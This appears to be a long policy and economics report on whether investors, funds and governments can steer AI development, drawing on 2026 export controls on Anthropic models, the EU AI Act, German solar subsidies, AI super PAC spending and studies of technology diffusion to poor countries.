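Drago hopes that markets will correct some of the damage themselves. People who fear losing their jobs will pay for AI that helps them compete, much as overeating helped create a market for weight-loss drugs. If this market becomes as large as Drago expects, ordinary investors should want to fund it, so a mission-driven investor will add little. Drago argues for acting now because workers can pay for such tools only while they still have wages.

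### Where demand leaves room for funders

Early funders can still affect timing. Finkelstein's results suggest that a product close to completion has an advantage when demand suddenly appears. A funder could pay to develop and test a clinical AI tool before any health service has the budget to buy it. If a government later decides to pay, companies can start selling within months instead of only then beginning the research. If no buyer comes, the money is wasted, as happened to many clean-technology investors.

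Funders have more room to change what gets built when a product has large public benefits but few paying customers. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that companies do too little research on diseases such as malaria because the people who suffer from them can pay so little. Some safety tools and AI for poor clinics have the same problem, so funding them probably adds more to what the market would produce anyway.

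A funder could try to create demand by promising to buy the product, but this may not draw in much research. In Finkelstein's study, each extra dollar of expected annual sales led companies to spend about 6 cents more a year on developing vaccines. At that rate, a promise to buy $10 million of diagnostic tools every year would add about $600,000 a year in development spending. Clinics would also get the tools, but a funder who mainly wanted better technology might do more by paying developers directly. The figure for AI could be higher, since testing software usually costs less than running a vaccine trial.

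Funders probably have the most freedom to choose which research to support before anyone knows what customers will want. In 2015, OpenAI had no product to sell and customers could not have asked for ChatGPT, so demand had little influence on the research its donors and founders chose. They also had little idea which products that research would lead to. Donors who wanted a counterweight to Google helped start OpenAI, whose technology now answers customer complaints, and they could not have reserved that technology for clinics through the terms of their original gifts.

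## Do governments outweigh investors?

Governments can stop a use of AI faster and more completely than any early investor can. They can also create a market for a technology that investors alone would have developed much later, as Germany and China did for solar panels, but doing so takes many years and a lot of public money. AI investors have tried to influence governments by spending heavily on elections, with poor results so far in the United States.

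### A letter that switched off two models

In mid-June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners and can apply even to those living in the United States. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic shut the models off for every customer to ensure it complied.

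The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The models returned the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to fears about cybersecurity.

No investor in Anthropic could have done this. Even Amazon's and Google's large stakes carry no general vote. If the nurses' tool had run on Fable 5, clinics in Rwanda would have lost it overnight, and the tool's investors could only have looked for another model.

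But the ban lasted less than three weeks, and there is no public evidence that it changed what Anthropic builds. The government's motives are also in dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were less worried about the models than angry with Anthropic, which had insisted on limits on Claude's military use. The article accepts, as Anthropic does, that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls the way officials did it arbitrary.

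Export controls worked quickly because both models run on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. A government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, as they have many of Alibaba's. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad. If foreign customers switch to a Chinese model with the same abilities, the controls change who supplies the technology but do not stop its use.

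### Voluntary tests and European fines

Less than two weeks before the ban, President Trump signed an executive order on the release of advanced models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the order told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Developers of the most capable models could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

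Some critics think it created a licensing system anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the Anthropic ban and OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer the new models only to organisations the government had vetted, because of pressure from the administration. Companies have a strong reason to volunteer when they have just seen a rival lose its best products.

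Agencies had until 1 August to design the tests and the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls such case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

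Secrecy makes the framework a poor way to steer AI. Officials can delay a model that worries them, but start-ups deciding what to build next year and investors choosing between teams cannot take into account a rule they have never seen.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their makers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion.

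The Act also bans some uses of AI. Since February 2025, it has barred European employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This affects the direction of AI more clearly than the Anthropic ban did, because it makes one kind of product unprofitable in a large market without affecting others. The rule applies no matter who funds emotion-reading software, while an investor's refusal to fund it stops it only if nobody else will.

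### How governments made solar power cheap

Solar power is probably the best example of governments steering a technology by paying people to use it. Scientists at AT&T's Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. For decades the cells were too expensive for ordinary electricity, though the American space programme bought them for satellites.

A German law passed in 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for 20 years, and the companies passed the cost on to their customers. In 2004 the owner of a small rooftop system could earn about €0.57 per kilowatt-hour, roughly three times what households paid for electricity. A system producing 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year would bring in about €1,700 annually, or €34,000 over the 20 years. By 2010 Germany was installing about two fifths of the world's new solar capacity.

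Chinese companies supplied many of the panels. Shi Zhengrong, a solar researcher trained in Australia, founded Suntech in 2001 with about $6 million from investors linked to the city government of Wuxi. The company sold most of its panels abroad, and Germany was a major customer. State banks later lent Chinese manufacturers large sums to build factories. China began its own national system of guaranteed prices in 2011 and soon became the largest market as well as the largest producer.

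The price of solar panels fell by more than 90 percent between 2000 and 2020. Historically, it has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total capacity ever installed has doubled. That total rose from a little over 1 gigawatt in 2000 to more than 700 gigawatts in 2020, or about nine doublings, which would be expected to leave the price at:

0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent of its starting level

Demand may not have caused the whole fall in solar panel prices. Lower prices caused some of the growth in sales, and research would have improved the panels even in a smaller market. But manufacturers build huge factories only if they expect to sell what those factories make, and for most of the 2000s governments created most of the demand.

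Private investors mattered too. Suntech raised about $400 million when it listed in New York in 2005, and other Chinese manufacturers followed. In the United States, the Walton family's investment firm bought control of the company that became First Solar in 1999, before Germany passed its law. First Solar made thin-film panels, a technology on which many venture investors later lost their money in the clean-technology boom, but it survived and grew, largely by selling to Germany. Its early backers sustained an alternative to silicon until a government created a market for it, which is about the best result an early investor in the nurses' tool could hope for.

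Many other investors lost money even though the technology succeeded. The German company Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012, and Suntech defaulted on its bonds in 2013. German households kept paying for the policy through a surcharge on their electricity bills. The surcharge covered all renewable energy and reached almost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017. Germany's support helped make solar power cheap worldwide but did not keep the manufacturing in Germany.

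This supports the argument that clean-energy start-ups failed mainly because demand was too weak. A private fund would also struggle to copy the policy, because most of the benefit went to people outside Germany who had paid nothing for it, and no investor could have collected a return from them.

A government could do something similar for AI by promising to pay for each patient whom a rural clinic assesses with an approved diagnostic tool. Germany paid for electricity, so it never had to choose the best solar company, and a health service could likewise pay for accurate diagnoses without choosing a supplier. The effect on costs would probably be weaker, because much of the fall in solar prices came from larger factories and better manufacturing, while software costs almost nothing to copy. The guarantee would help mainly by paying for local trials, training data and support in languages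 that companies now ignore.

### Governments as customers

Governments can also steer a technology by using it themselves. American missile and space programmes bought early microchips when the chips were too expensive for most other customers, much as the US Navy did with light-water reactors. The missile and space programmes paid for small, reliable chips, so manufacturers learned to make them.

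There is much less evidence for AI. Transformer reports that the US government called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to set limits on military use. Such a label threatens more than one contract, because it can discourage other government suppliers from using Anthropic's models. The case shows that a government can heavily penalize a company for refusing its terms, but not that military demand has changed which abilities Anthropic or its rivals develop. Even a large buyer might have little effect on development if soldiers and office workers want the same general-purpose model.

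### Should a government wait for the harm to appear?

A government that can stop a technology still has to decide when to do so. Gans's model of why research gathers around a leading design also covers this decision. In the model, either of two designs, A and B, may prove harmful, and people discover the harm mainly by using them.

Gans finds that too many researchers work on whichever of two designs is ahead, even if neither is harmful. Some concentration is sensible because the leading design is more useful to more people. But researchers share the rewards of success and ignore how their move affects the design they leave. Suppose a researcher leaves design B to become the 71st working on A, the leading design. This raises A's chance of progress by 0.3 percentage points and lowers B's by a full point. The researcher can earn more by moving even if the move is bad for everyone else. An investor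 who keeps people working on B could therefore do some good even if B never catches up.

The choice of rule matters most when a harmful design could still become worth using. Suppose an early version brings its best-suited user 10 units of benefit but does 15 units of harm to others. An improved version brings 20 units of benefit and does the same harm. Other users get less benefit and do proportionally less harm. If both designs are known to be harmful and each has a 50 percent chance of improving, Gans's model gives these results:

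| Rule | Average net benefit across users |
|---|---|
| Ban further research, but allow use | −3.75 |
| Ban use | 0 |
| No rule | 0.4 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 2.2 |
| Liability for the harm | 2.2 |

Banning research is the worst option because people keep using the early version, which does more harm than good. Banning use prevents that harm but gives researchers no reason to improve either design. A tax works better because people avoid the early version but will still pay for the improved one, so research continues.

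Liability means that whoever causes the harm must pay for it afterwards. It does as well as a tax in this example and can do better when people know that A is harmful but are unsure about B. A tax on A alone makes B look safe, so users rush to it. Under liability, users of B must also consider what they might owe if it turns out to be harmful.

But liability deters people only up to the amount they can pay. A start-up with $10 million cannot compensate victims for $1 billion of harm, and its investors normally lose no more than their stake. In Gans's model, a limit of this kind causes too many people to use B when its harm is uncertain. Requiring start-ups to buy insurance would help. It would also create customers for the AI insurance standards that one of SAIF's companies sells, so a law could make a safety investment profitable.

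The size of the harm also affects whether extra research on the leader can be better insurance than a second design. Suppose each design in this example has a 50 percent chance of being harmful. Putting even more researchers on the leader than the market does can then be best only if the harm is below 15 units. If the harm is 15 units or more, society should spread researchers more evenly than the market does.

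The results hold only if harm is moderate. If harm exceeded 20 units in this example, even the improved version would not be worth using, and the case for a ban would be much stronger. Some people who want to steer transformative AI fear a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue, and liability after the event would not address that risk.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI while still learning about its risks. They find that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. For example, 2 percent of industries might adopt it in the first year, 5 percent by the second and 12 percent by the third. They also find that if the damage is proportional to the gain in productivity, faster technological progress calls for slower adoption. A more powerful technology would do more damage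 if people misused it, so there is more to gain from learning about the risks first.

Gans assumes in his main model that people must use a technology to discover its harms, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can learn about the harms as time passes. If Gans is right, people learn nothing from a complete pause unless researchers can find the harms in a laboratory. A small trial would be better, such as using the diagnostic tool in 20 clinics before offering it to 2,000.

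Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every industry helps but is usually not enough. An AI tool that issues refunds should probably face different restrictions from one that diagnoses patients, because a mistaken refund is easier to correct than a mistaken diagnosis. An early investor cannot set the pace at which the whole economy adopts either tool, but one who pays for careful trials can give governments better evidence for setting it.

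### Can anyone predict which AI will help workers?

A government has to know which AI helps workers before it can favour it. *AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues that officials cannot know this. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, was still looking for uses for it in 1964 and called it "a solution seeking a problem". Lasers now read barcodes, carry telephone calls and help surgeons operate.

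The essay applies this to "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity enough to create jobs elsewhere. Self-checkout machines are a common example. To identify one in advance, an official would have to predict whether a technology will replace or assist workers, how much it will raise companies' productivity, and whether suppliers or customers will hire more people as a result. The official would also have to guess what later inventions might depend on it.

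Automatic telephone switches replaced thousands of female operators. Many never found work again or ended up in worse-paid jobs, although younger women entering the labour market found other work without a large fall in wages. The switches also led to the digital equipment behind modern telecommunications. The Economic Innovation Group concludes that governments should help displaced workers and leave the technology alone. But one success chosen with hindsight cannot show that every so-so technology will lead to something better, and a slower introduction might have spared many operators at little cost.

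The same ignorance counts against investors who want to steer AI. A fund that backs AI to help workers has to make the same predictions as the official, usually with less data about the labour market. The fund will eventually learn from sales whether the product is popular, but not whether nurses' jobs improved. An ordinary investor has an easier task because they only have to guess what will sell.

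However, investors' mistakes are usually smaller. If a fund wrongly decides that the call-centre tool is useless, another fund can still back it, whereas a national ban removes it from the whole market. Investors also make many different bets, so one of them may back the next laser by accident. But a government can wait to see which uses cause harm before it acts, while an early investor has to choose before anyone has used the product.

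This helps explain why governments are better at blocking uses than at creating them. Officials who ban an existing product can at least examine the harm it does, even if they cannot see which later inventions they are giving up. To create a new use, they have to find something that people will want and that companies can build. Germany's solar policy avoided part of this problem by paying for a result that was easy to measure, but "AI that is good for workers" is much harder to define in a contract.

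The Economic Innovation Group makes an exception for public research grants, arguing that the officials who award them do not try to predict effects on jobs. But grants change the direction of invention, so ignoring jobs when awarding them only makes the effect on workers unplanned. The essay is more convincing when it warns that a few large AI companies, which understand the technology better than their regulators, could shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

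### AI investors' money in politics

Investors can try to steer AI by influencing the governments that regulate it. The largest attempt so far is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single national standard that would override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

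By April 2026 the network had raised more than $140 million. That month, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that all $25 million raised by its main committee in the first quarter had come from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a related non-profit, on condition that the money is not spent on elections. AI money therefore went to opposing sides, and some of its effect cancelled out.

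The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on the safety of advanced AI and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, then promised to pursue the same AI rules, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Its overall record looked good at first. A CNBC article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says that 25 of the 28 candidates the committee had backed won their primaries, with two still to vote. Such figures can mislead because a committee can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites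 but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

AI committees spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress over the whole campaign. Sledge reports that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races, and links this caution to public anger about data centres and jobs. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

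Leading the Future also backed Republicans who lost in Montana and North Carolina, though a Democrat it supported in Florida won. Public First had mixed results too. It spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost, and $960,000 in the primary supporting an Alabama Republican who lost in November (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

We cannot tell from these results how much difference the money made. Many of the losing Republicans would probably have lost without AI money, since Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Some candidates might have done worse without the money. Still, voters were willing to oppose the industry. On the same day, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election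 bet lost in South Carolina*. Stan also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The donations did not protect OpenAI from the federal government either. Brockman was among Leading the Future's biggest donors, yet OpenAI had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The $79 million was about 0.1 percent of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in a single round, so AI investors could afford to spend far more at the next election. They may also have influence that election results do not reveal. For example, a politician who sees $8 million spent against Bores might quietly drop a bill on AI safety.

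## Who benefits first, and what decides it?

People in rich countries and people whose jobs require a lot of education have used AI the most so far. For people outside these groups, benefiting later makes almost no difference to some but is fatal for others. An early investor can help them benefit sooner by funding products designed for them. Once a product exists, company managers, governments and customers' budgets have more influence than the investor over who gets it.

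### Four ways to benefit

People can benefit from a technology by using it, owning it, working with it or receiving its results. The nurses' diagnostic tool could benefit different people in each way:

| Way to benefit | Who benefits | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Using it | Rural clinics | Equipment, an internet connection and a version in the right language |
| Owning it | Founders, staff and investors | Shares bought or earned before their price rises |
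| Working with it | Nurses | A job that the tool makes more productive |
| Receiving its results | Patients | A clinic they can reach and afford |

The same person can both gain and lose from AI. For example, a call-centre worker may get faster refunds as a shopper and then lose their job to the same software. People can also benefit from AI without ever using it, as when a patient recovers thanks to a medicine that AI helped discover.

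Whether people get their income from assets or from work matters most when AI replaces workers. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which households differ in skill and wealth. In one version, automation raises total consumption by 18 percent and the stock of capital by 63 percent. But low-skill households with little wealth can consume less even when total consumption rises, because automation threatens their wages and they own few assets that gain from it. A tax high enough to stop automation would protect their wages but would also prevent all of that growth.

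### Early arrival and heavy use

A technology can reach a country early and still help few people there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates the adoption lag from the intensity of use, both of which diffusion depends on. The adoption lag is how long a technology takes to arrive in a country after its invention. The intensity of use is how much the country then uses it, adjusted for the size of its economy.

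The study covered 25 major technologies from the past 200 years in 139 countries. The curves showing use of a technology such as the telephone over time had much the same shape in different countries. A curve further to the right meant the technology had arrived later, and a lower curve meant the country used it less.

The average adoption lag was 42 years. The lag has shrunk over time, and it has shrunk faster in poor countries than in rich ones. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached poor countries within a few years of reaching rich ones, whereas steamships and mechanical spindles took much longer.

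The gap in how intensively countries used a technology, however, was wider for newer technologies. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about 47 percent as intensively as Western ones (which include Japan in the study). At that ratio, if a diagnostic tool reached two countries in the same year and 80 percent of clinics in the richer one eventually used it, only about 38 percent of clinics in the poorer one would.

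In 1820 the average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in the diffusion of technology account for about three quarters of the increase. The late arrival of technologies mattered most in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use of them mattered most in the twentieth.

An investor who makes the nurses' tool available three years sooner shortens the adoption lag but may have no effect on intensity. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged, but they mention possible causes such as missing roads, scarce credit and interest groups that obstruct a technology. The equivalents for clinical AI might be unreliable electricity, untrained staff and a health ministry that will not pay. Software costs much less to copy than cars or telephone lines, so the gap in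 intensity could be smaller for AI, but the first figures are not encouraging.

### Who uses AI now

Anthropic measures the use of its Claude chatbot in its Economic Index by dividing each country's share of use by its share of the world's working-age people. A country with 2 percent of those people and 1 percent of the use would score 0.5. In the September 2025 edition, use rose strongly with national income:

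| Country | Claude use relative to working-age population |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

The average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. The United States accounted for 21.6 percent of total use, and India came second, but only because it has so many people, according to Anthropic. Income is not the only influence, since Utah used Claude almost as much per person as Washington, DC, which ranked first in the United States.

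These figures cover one company's chatbot, so they miss Nigerians who use a rival's product or a downloaded model. They are also a poor measure of results, because one nurse with one account could help thousands of patients.

Microsoft's estimates cover AI products more broadly and show a smaller gap. In the second half of 2025, 24.7 percent of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1 percent in the global South. Both figures had risen since the first half of the year, and the gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. Among companies in the European Union, 55 percent of large ones used AI in 2025, compared with 17 percent of small ones, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

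Use also varies by occupation. Anthropic (2026) studied conversations from November 2025 and found that people used Claude for tasks that require more education than the average task in the economy. Anthropic also estimated how much of each occupation's work Claude could do, giving more weight to important tasks and to those at which Claude usually succeeded. By this estimate, Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

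A high score on that measure could mean that database architects will earn more because each can do more work, or that companies will need fewer of them. Records of conversations cannot show which. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) began surveying people about how AI is changing their work and opportunities, which may help, although people's impressions are a poor substitute for data on wages.

### Technology designed for somewhere else

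Some technologies spread slowly because their inventors designed them for problems that other potential users don't have. Seed companies have developed genetically modified maize to resist the corn rootworm, which American farmers call the billion-dollar bug because of the losses it causes. That maize works less well against the maize stalk borer, which destroys about a tenth of Kenya's maize crop each year.

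Moscona and Sastry (2022), in *Inappropriate Technology*, tested whether this problem is general. They compiled data on where every known crop pest and disease lives and which plants it attacks, then calculated how much each crop's pests and diseases differ between each pair of countries. Patents were concentrated on the pests of rich, research-intensive countries. For a typical crop and pair of countries, differences in pests reduced the transfer of new plant varieties by 30 percent. Countries also grew less of a crop if its local pests differed from those in the countries that led research on it.

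Moscona and Sastry then used a model to compare present farm productivity with what it would be if researchers knew as much about the pests of neglected countries as about those of the research leaders. They estimated that the present mismatch causes a loss of 58 percent of average global farm productivity. They describe this comparison as deliberately extreme, and no realistic research budget would close the whole gap. The mismatch also explained only about 15 percent of the difference in productivity between countries, or 15 to 20 percent according to Moscona and Sastry (2025). The rest has other causes, such as poor roads and expensive fertiliser.

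The same study offers some of the best evidence that a funder can change who benefits. In the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, plant breeders developed new crop varieties for parts of the tropics, with much of the early money coming from the Rockefeller and Ford foundations. Farmers in places with pests like those around the breeding centres adopted more of the new varieties and grew more of those crops. Governments helped a great deal by paying for irrigation and fertiliser, but the varieties had to be bred before they could spread.

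A diagnostic AI could have a similar problem. If its developers train it on records from American hospitals, it may diagnose heart disease well but malaria badly, and it may recommend scans that a clinic can't order. AI is easier to adapt than a seed, since a general model can already translate between many languages, but someone still has to collect local records and test the tool on local patients. An early investor who pays for this work partly decides which patients the tool can help.

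### Does it matter where investors are?

Lerner, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Appropriate Entrepreneurship?*, ask a similar question about venture capital. In 2001, 85 percent of the world's venture money went to companies in the United States and only 5 percent to companies in developing countries. By 2019 China alone received 38 percent. Chinese start-ups often solved problems that American ones did not face, such as delivering goods to hard-to-reach places, so their methods might suit other developing countries better.

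The study used data on 169,505 venture deals in 152 countries. It measured how closely each country resembled China in ways that matter to a particular industry, such as literacy and class sizes for education companies. It then checked whether venture investment grew fastest in industries that China had come to lead, in countries that resembled China in the relevant ways. This comparison removes the effect of anything that raised investment across a whole country or industry, such as a general boom in educational software.

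Lerner and colleagues estimate that China's rise increased venture activity in other emerging markets by 42 percent. Chinese investors supplied little of the money, since they took part in only 2.5 percent of the deals. Local investors funded most of the new companies, many of which copied Chinese businesses. To check that China's rise was the cause, they looked at industries that Chinese policy had happened to hold back and found similar results. For instance, limits on private access to weather data had restrained Chinese climate-data companies.

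More of the new companies went public or found a buyer, while the number of failures did not change. Countries also did better on measures of well-being in the industries where the study predicted more start-ups, but that is only a correlation. The paper discloses that Lerner has earned money advising venture funds, their investors and governments.

This is good evidence that the location of early investment affects whose problems entrepreneurs try to solve. But the effect came from the rise of the world's second-largest venture industry, and one fund could not reproduce it. The growth was also concentrated in services that companies cannot easily sell across borders. A chatbot that anyone can reach online is easier to export, so local investors may matter less for it than for a clinical service that needs local licences and staff.

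### Who chooses the first users?

Access to the most capable models depends heavily on decisions by the companies that make them. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to organisations it has approved. The company's managers choose these organisations, and its early backers have no vote.

Governments can overrule a company's managers, as the American government did when it cut off Mythos 5 in June 2026, and they may see a new model before any customer does. So a frontier model's first users are usually the company's own staff, followed in some cases by government testers and approved organisations, and later by ordinary customers.

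People outside this group may still benefit from the results. If an approved security company uses a restricted model to find a flaw in hospital software, patients are safer even though their hospital cannot use the model. But a company choosing whom to approve will probably find it easier to trust large, well-known organisations, which may not work on the problems that matter most to a rural clinic.

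Funders have more say over who benefits first if they pay for the product to reach particular people. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation could choose to begin their clinic programme in Rwanda because they were covering the cost. An investor who only buys shares in a company usually leaves that choice to its managers.

### What makes an innovation good for workers?

Whether people benefit from working with AI depends partly on the kind of AI. In the 2026 version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz say an innovation is better for workers if it makes them more productive instead of replacing them, if labour earns a large share of the income from the goods involved, and if the workers who gain are poor.

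Demand also matters, as Korinek and Stiglitz explain in the earlier version. Suppose the diagnostic tool halves the time a nurse needs for each patient. If cheaper care triples the number of patients, clinics need 50 percent more nursing hours. If it brings in only 50 percent more patients, they need 25 percent fewer hours, so the tool can assist every nurse who uses it and still reduce the number of nurses.

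Making machines more productive can raise wages more than making workers more productive does, if the economy needs both and cannot easily replace one with the other. Companies may also choose a less efficient technology because it makes workers easier to replace and so weakens their bargaining position.

Korinek and Stiglitz compare the market with a planner who cares about how income is distributed. If the planner could move money between people at no cost, the best policy would be to choose whatever technology produces the most and share the proceeds, so there would be no reason to steer technology. Steering becomes useful when redistribution is costly, because changing the technology is then another way to raise the incomes of the poor.

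In a simple example, with numbers that are not from the paper, an economy has one worker and one owner. Automation would produce $110,000 a year, with $16,000 going to the worker and $94,000 to the owner. An AI assistant would produce $106,000 a year, with $26,000 going to the worker and $80,000 to the owner. A competitive market would lead to automation because automation produces more in total.

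The government can tax the owner to help the worker, but some of the money is lost to administration, tax avoidance and reduced effort. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. The government should then keep transferring money until the loss to the owner outweighs the gain to the worker, which gives these incomes:

| Share of each dollar that reaches the worker | Automation: worker and owner | Assistant: worker and owner |
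|---|---|---|
| None | $16,000 and $94,000 | $26,000 and $80,000 |
| 50% | $31,500 and $63,000 | $33,000 and $66,000 |
| 90% | $50,300 and $55,900 | $49,000 and $54,400 |

Both people are better off with the assistant when half of each transferred dollar is lost, and with automation when only a tenth is lost. The dividing line is where about 71 percent of each dollar arrives. Steering is therefore worth more in a country with a weak safety net.

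This strengthens the case for funding AI that assists workers in poor countries, where governments often struggle to collect taxes and deliver benefits. It also suggests a problem with letting developers in rich countries choose between assisting workers and automating their jobs. Automation might be the better choice in Denmark, where displaced workers get generous support, but it might then spread to countries that offer them none. Acemoglu argues more broadly that markets ignore a technology's effects on inequality, even if society cares about them.

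The case for steering weakens if AI becomes good enough at replacing labour. Korinek and Stiglitz find that the benefits of steering at first grow as technology makes labour less valuable, because workers are poorer and need the help more. Beyond a threshold, the benefits shrink and redistribution becomes the better policy. Suppose automation in the example improves until it produces $300,000 a year, of which the worker gets $10,000, while the assistant produces $120,000, of which the worker gets $30,000. Even if half of every transferred dollar is lost, the worker ends up with $77,500 after transfers under automation and $37,500 with the assistant, so protecting the job would leave the worker worse off.

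This depends on somebody making the transfers. Without them, the worker gets $10,000 from automation and would much prefer the assistant. Korinek and Stiglitz note in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* that it may be impossible to compensate the losers from progress if redistribution costs too much.

A fund cannot tax anybody, so it has less to offer beyond the threshold, but it could still help spread ownership. In the article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests public stakes in AI companies, or a basic income that starts small and grows with capital income. Early investors and founders can arrange public stakes most cheaply, before the shares become valuable. Otherwise, the most an investor in worker-friendly AI can do may be to give governments more time to prepare.

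The model has a planner who can choose technology for the whole economy and knows how each option will affect wages. No investor has that power or knowledge, so the model shows when steering technology would be worthwhile, but not that early investors can do it.

### Does being first matter?

Getting a technology late does little harm when it spreads quickly and its early versions are poor. Countries that got mobile phones a few years late could buy better and cheaper ones, and many people there never needed a landline.

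The time it takes for models that anyone can download to match the best AI models is a rough measure of how long a head start in AI lasts. The research group Epoch AI put this lag at about a year in 2024. In October 2025, it estimated that downloadable models had trailed the best models by about three months on average. The two estimates used different methods, so they are not strictly comparable, and benchmarks can make a downloadable model look better than it is in daily use.

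If a delay of a few months is typical, exclusive access to a new model matters little to a clinic that needs two years to test a diagnostic tool and train its nurses, but it could matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers get the model first. Running a downloadable model also requires a computer and someone who can set it up, so the delay for a poor clinic may be much longer than three months.

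Delay is most serious when people die waiting. Combination drug treatment for HIV became standard in rich countries in 1996. It cost more than $10,000 per patient per year, though competition from generic drugs later cut the price to around $100 in poor countries. Patients who lived until then could be treated cheaply, but many died first. Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that more than 330,000 South Africans died between 2000 and 2005 because their government failed to provide the drugs in time. Drug companies and their investors had already paid to invent the drugs, but the government's delay determined who went without them.

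The same reasoning applies to the nurses' tool on a smaller scale. If it would prevent two deaths per clinic per year, bringing it to 200 clinics three years early would save 1,200 lives. But if those clinics had no electricity during those three years, they could not use the tool, and the early start would save nobody.

An early advantage can also grow. After China's rise, more people founded several companies in the countries that Lerner and colleagues studied, and the later companies were often in industries that China did not lead. Cities that started with more companies in the China-led industries later produced more new companies and more patents. A country that gets its first AI entrepreneurs early may therefore gain much more than their first products.

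Being first probably matters most for ownership. New Claude users in 2026 get a better product than the first customers did, but anyone who buys Anthropic's shares that year has missed nearly all of the rise that made Tallinn a billionaire. Early owners can also invest their gains in the next company. If AI reduces what people can earn from work, those who own little will find it increasingly hard to catch up.

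## Can funds set up to steer AI succeed?

Funds set up to steer AI can probably bring a neglected tool forward by months, and sometimes by years. They have the best chance with products that few customers will pay for. Supporting such a product usually means making grants or promising to buy it. Most specialist venture funds instead buy shares, often in companies that also attract ordinary investors.

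### Defence before danger

These funds draw on differential technology development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2002. Bostrom thought nobody could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, a vaccine ready a year before somebody releases an engineered virus could save millions of lives.

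In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin thinks each part of the name is necessary:

- Without the emphasis on defence, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent power by offering protection.
- Without decentralisation, the authority in charge can itself cause the disaster.
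- Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever secretly ignores the limits gets ahead.

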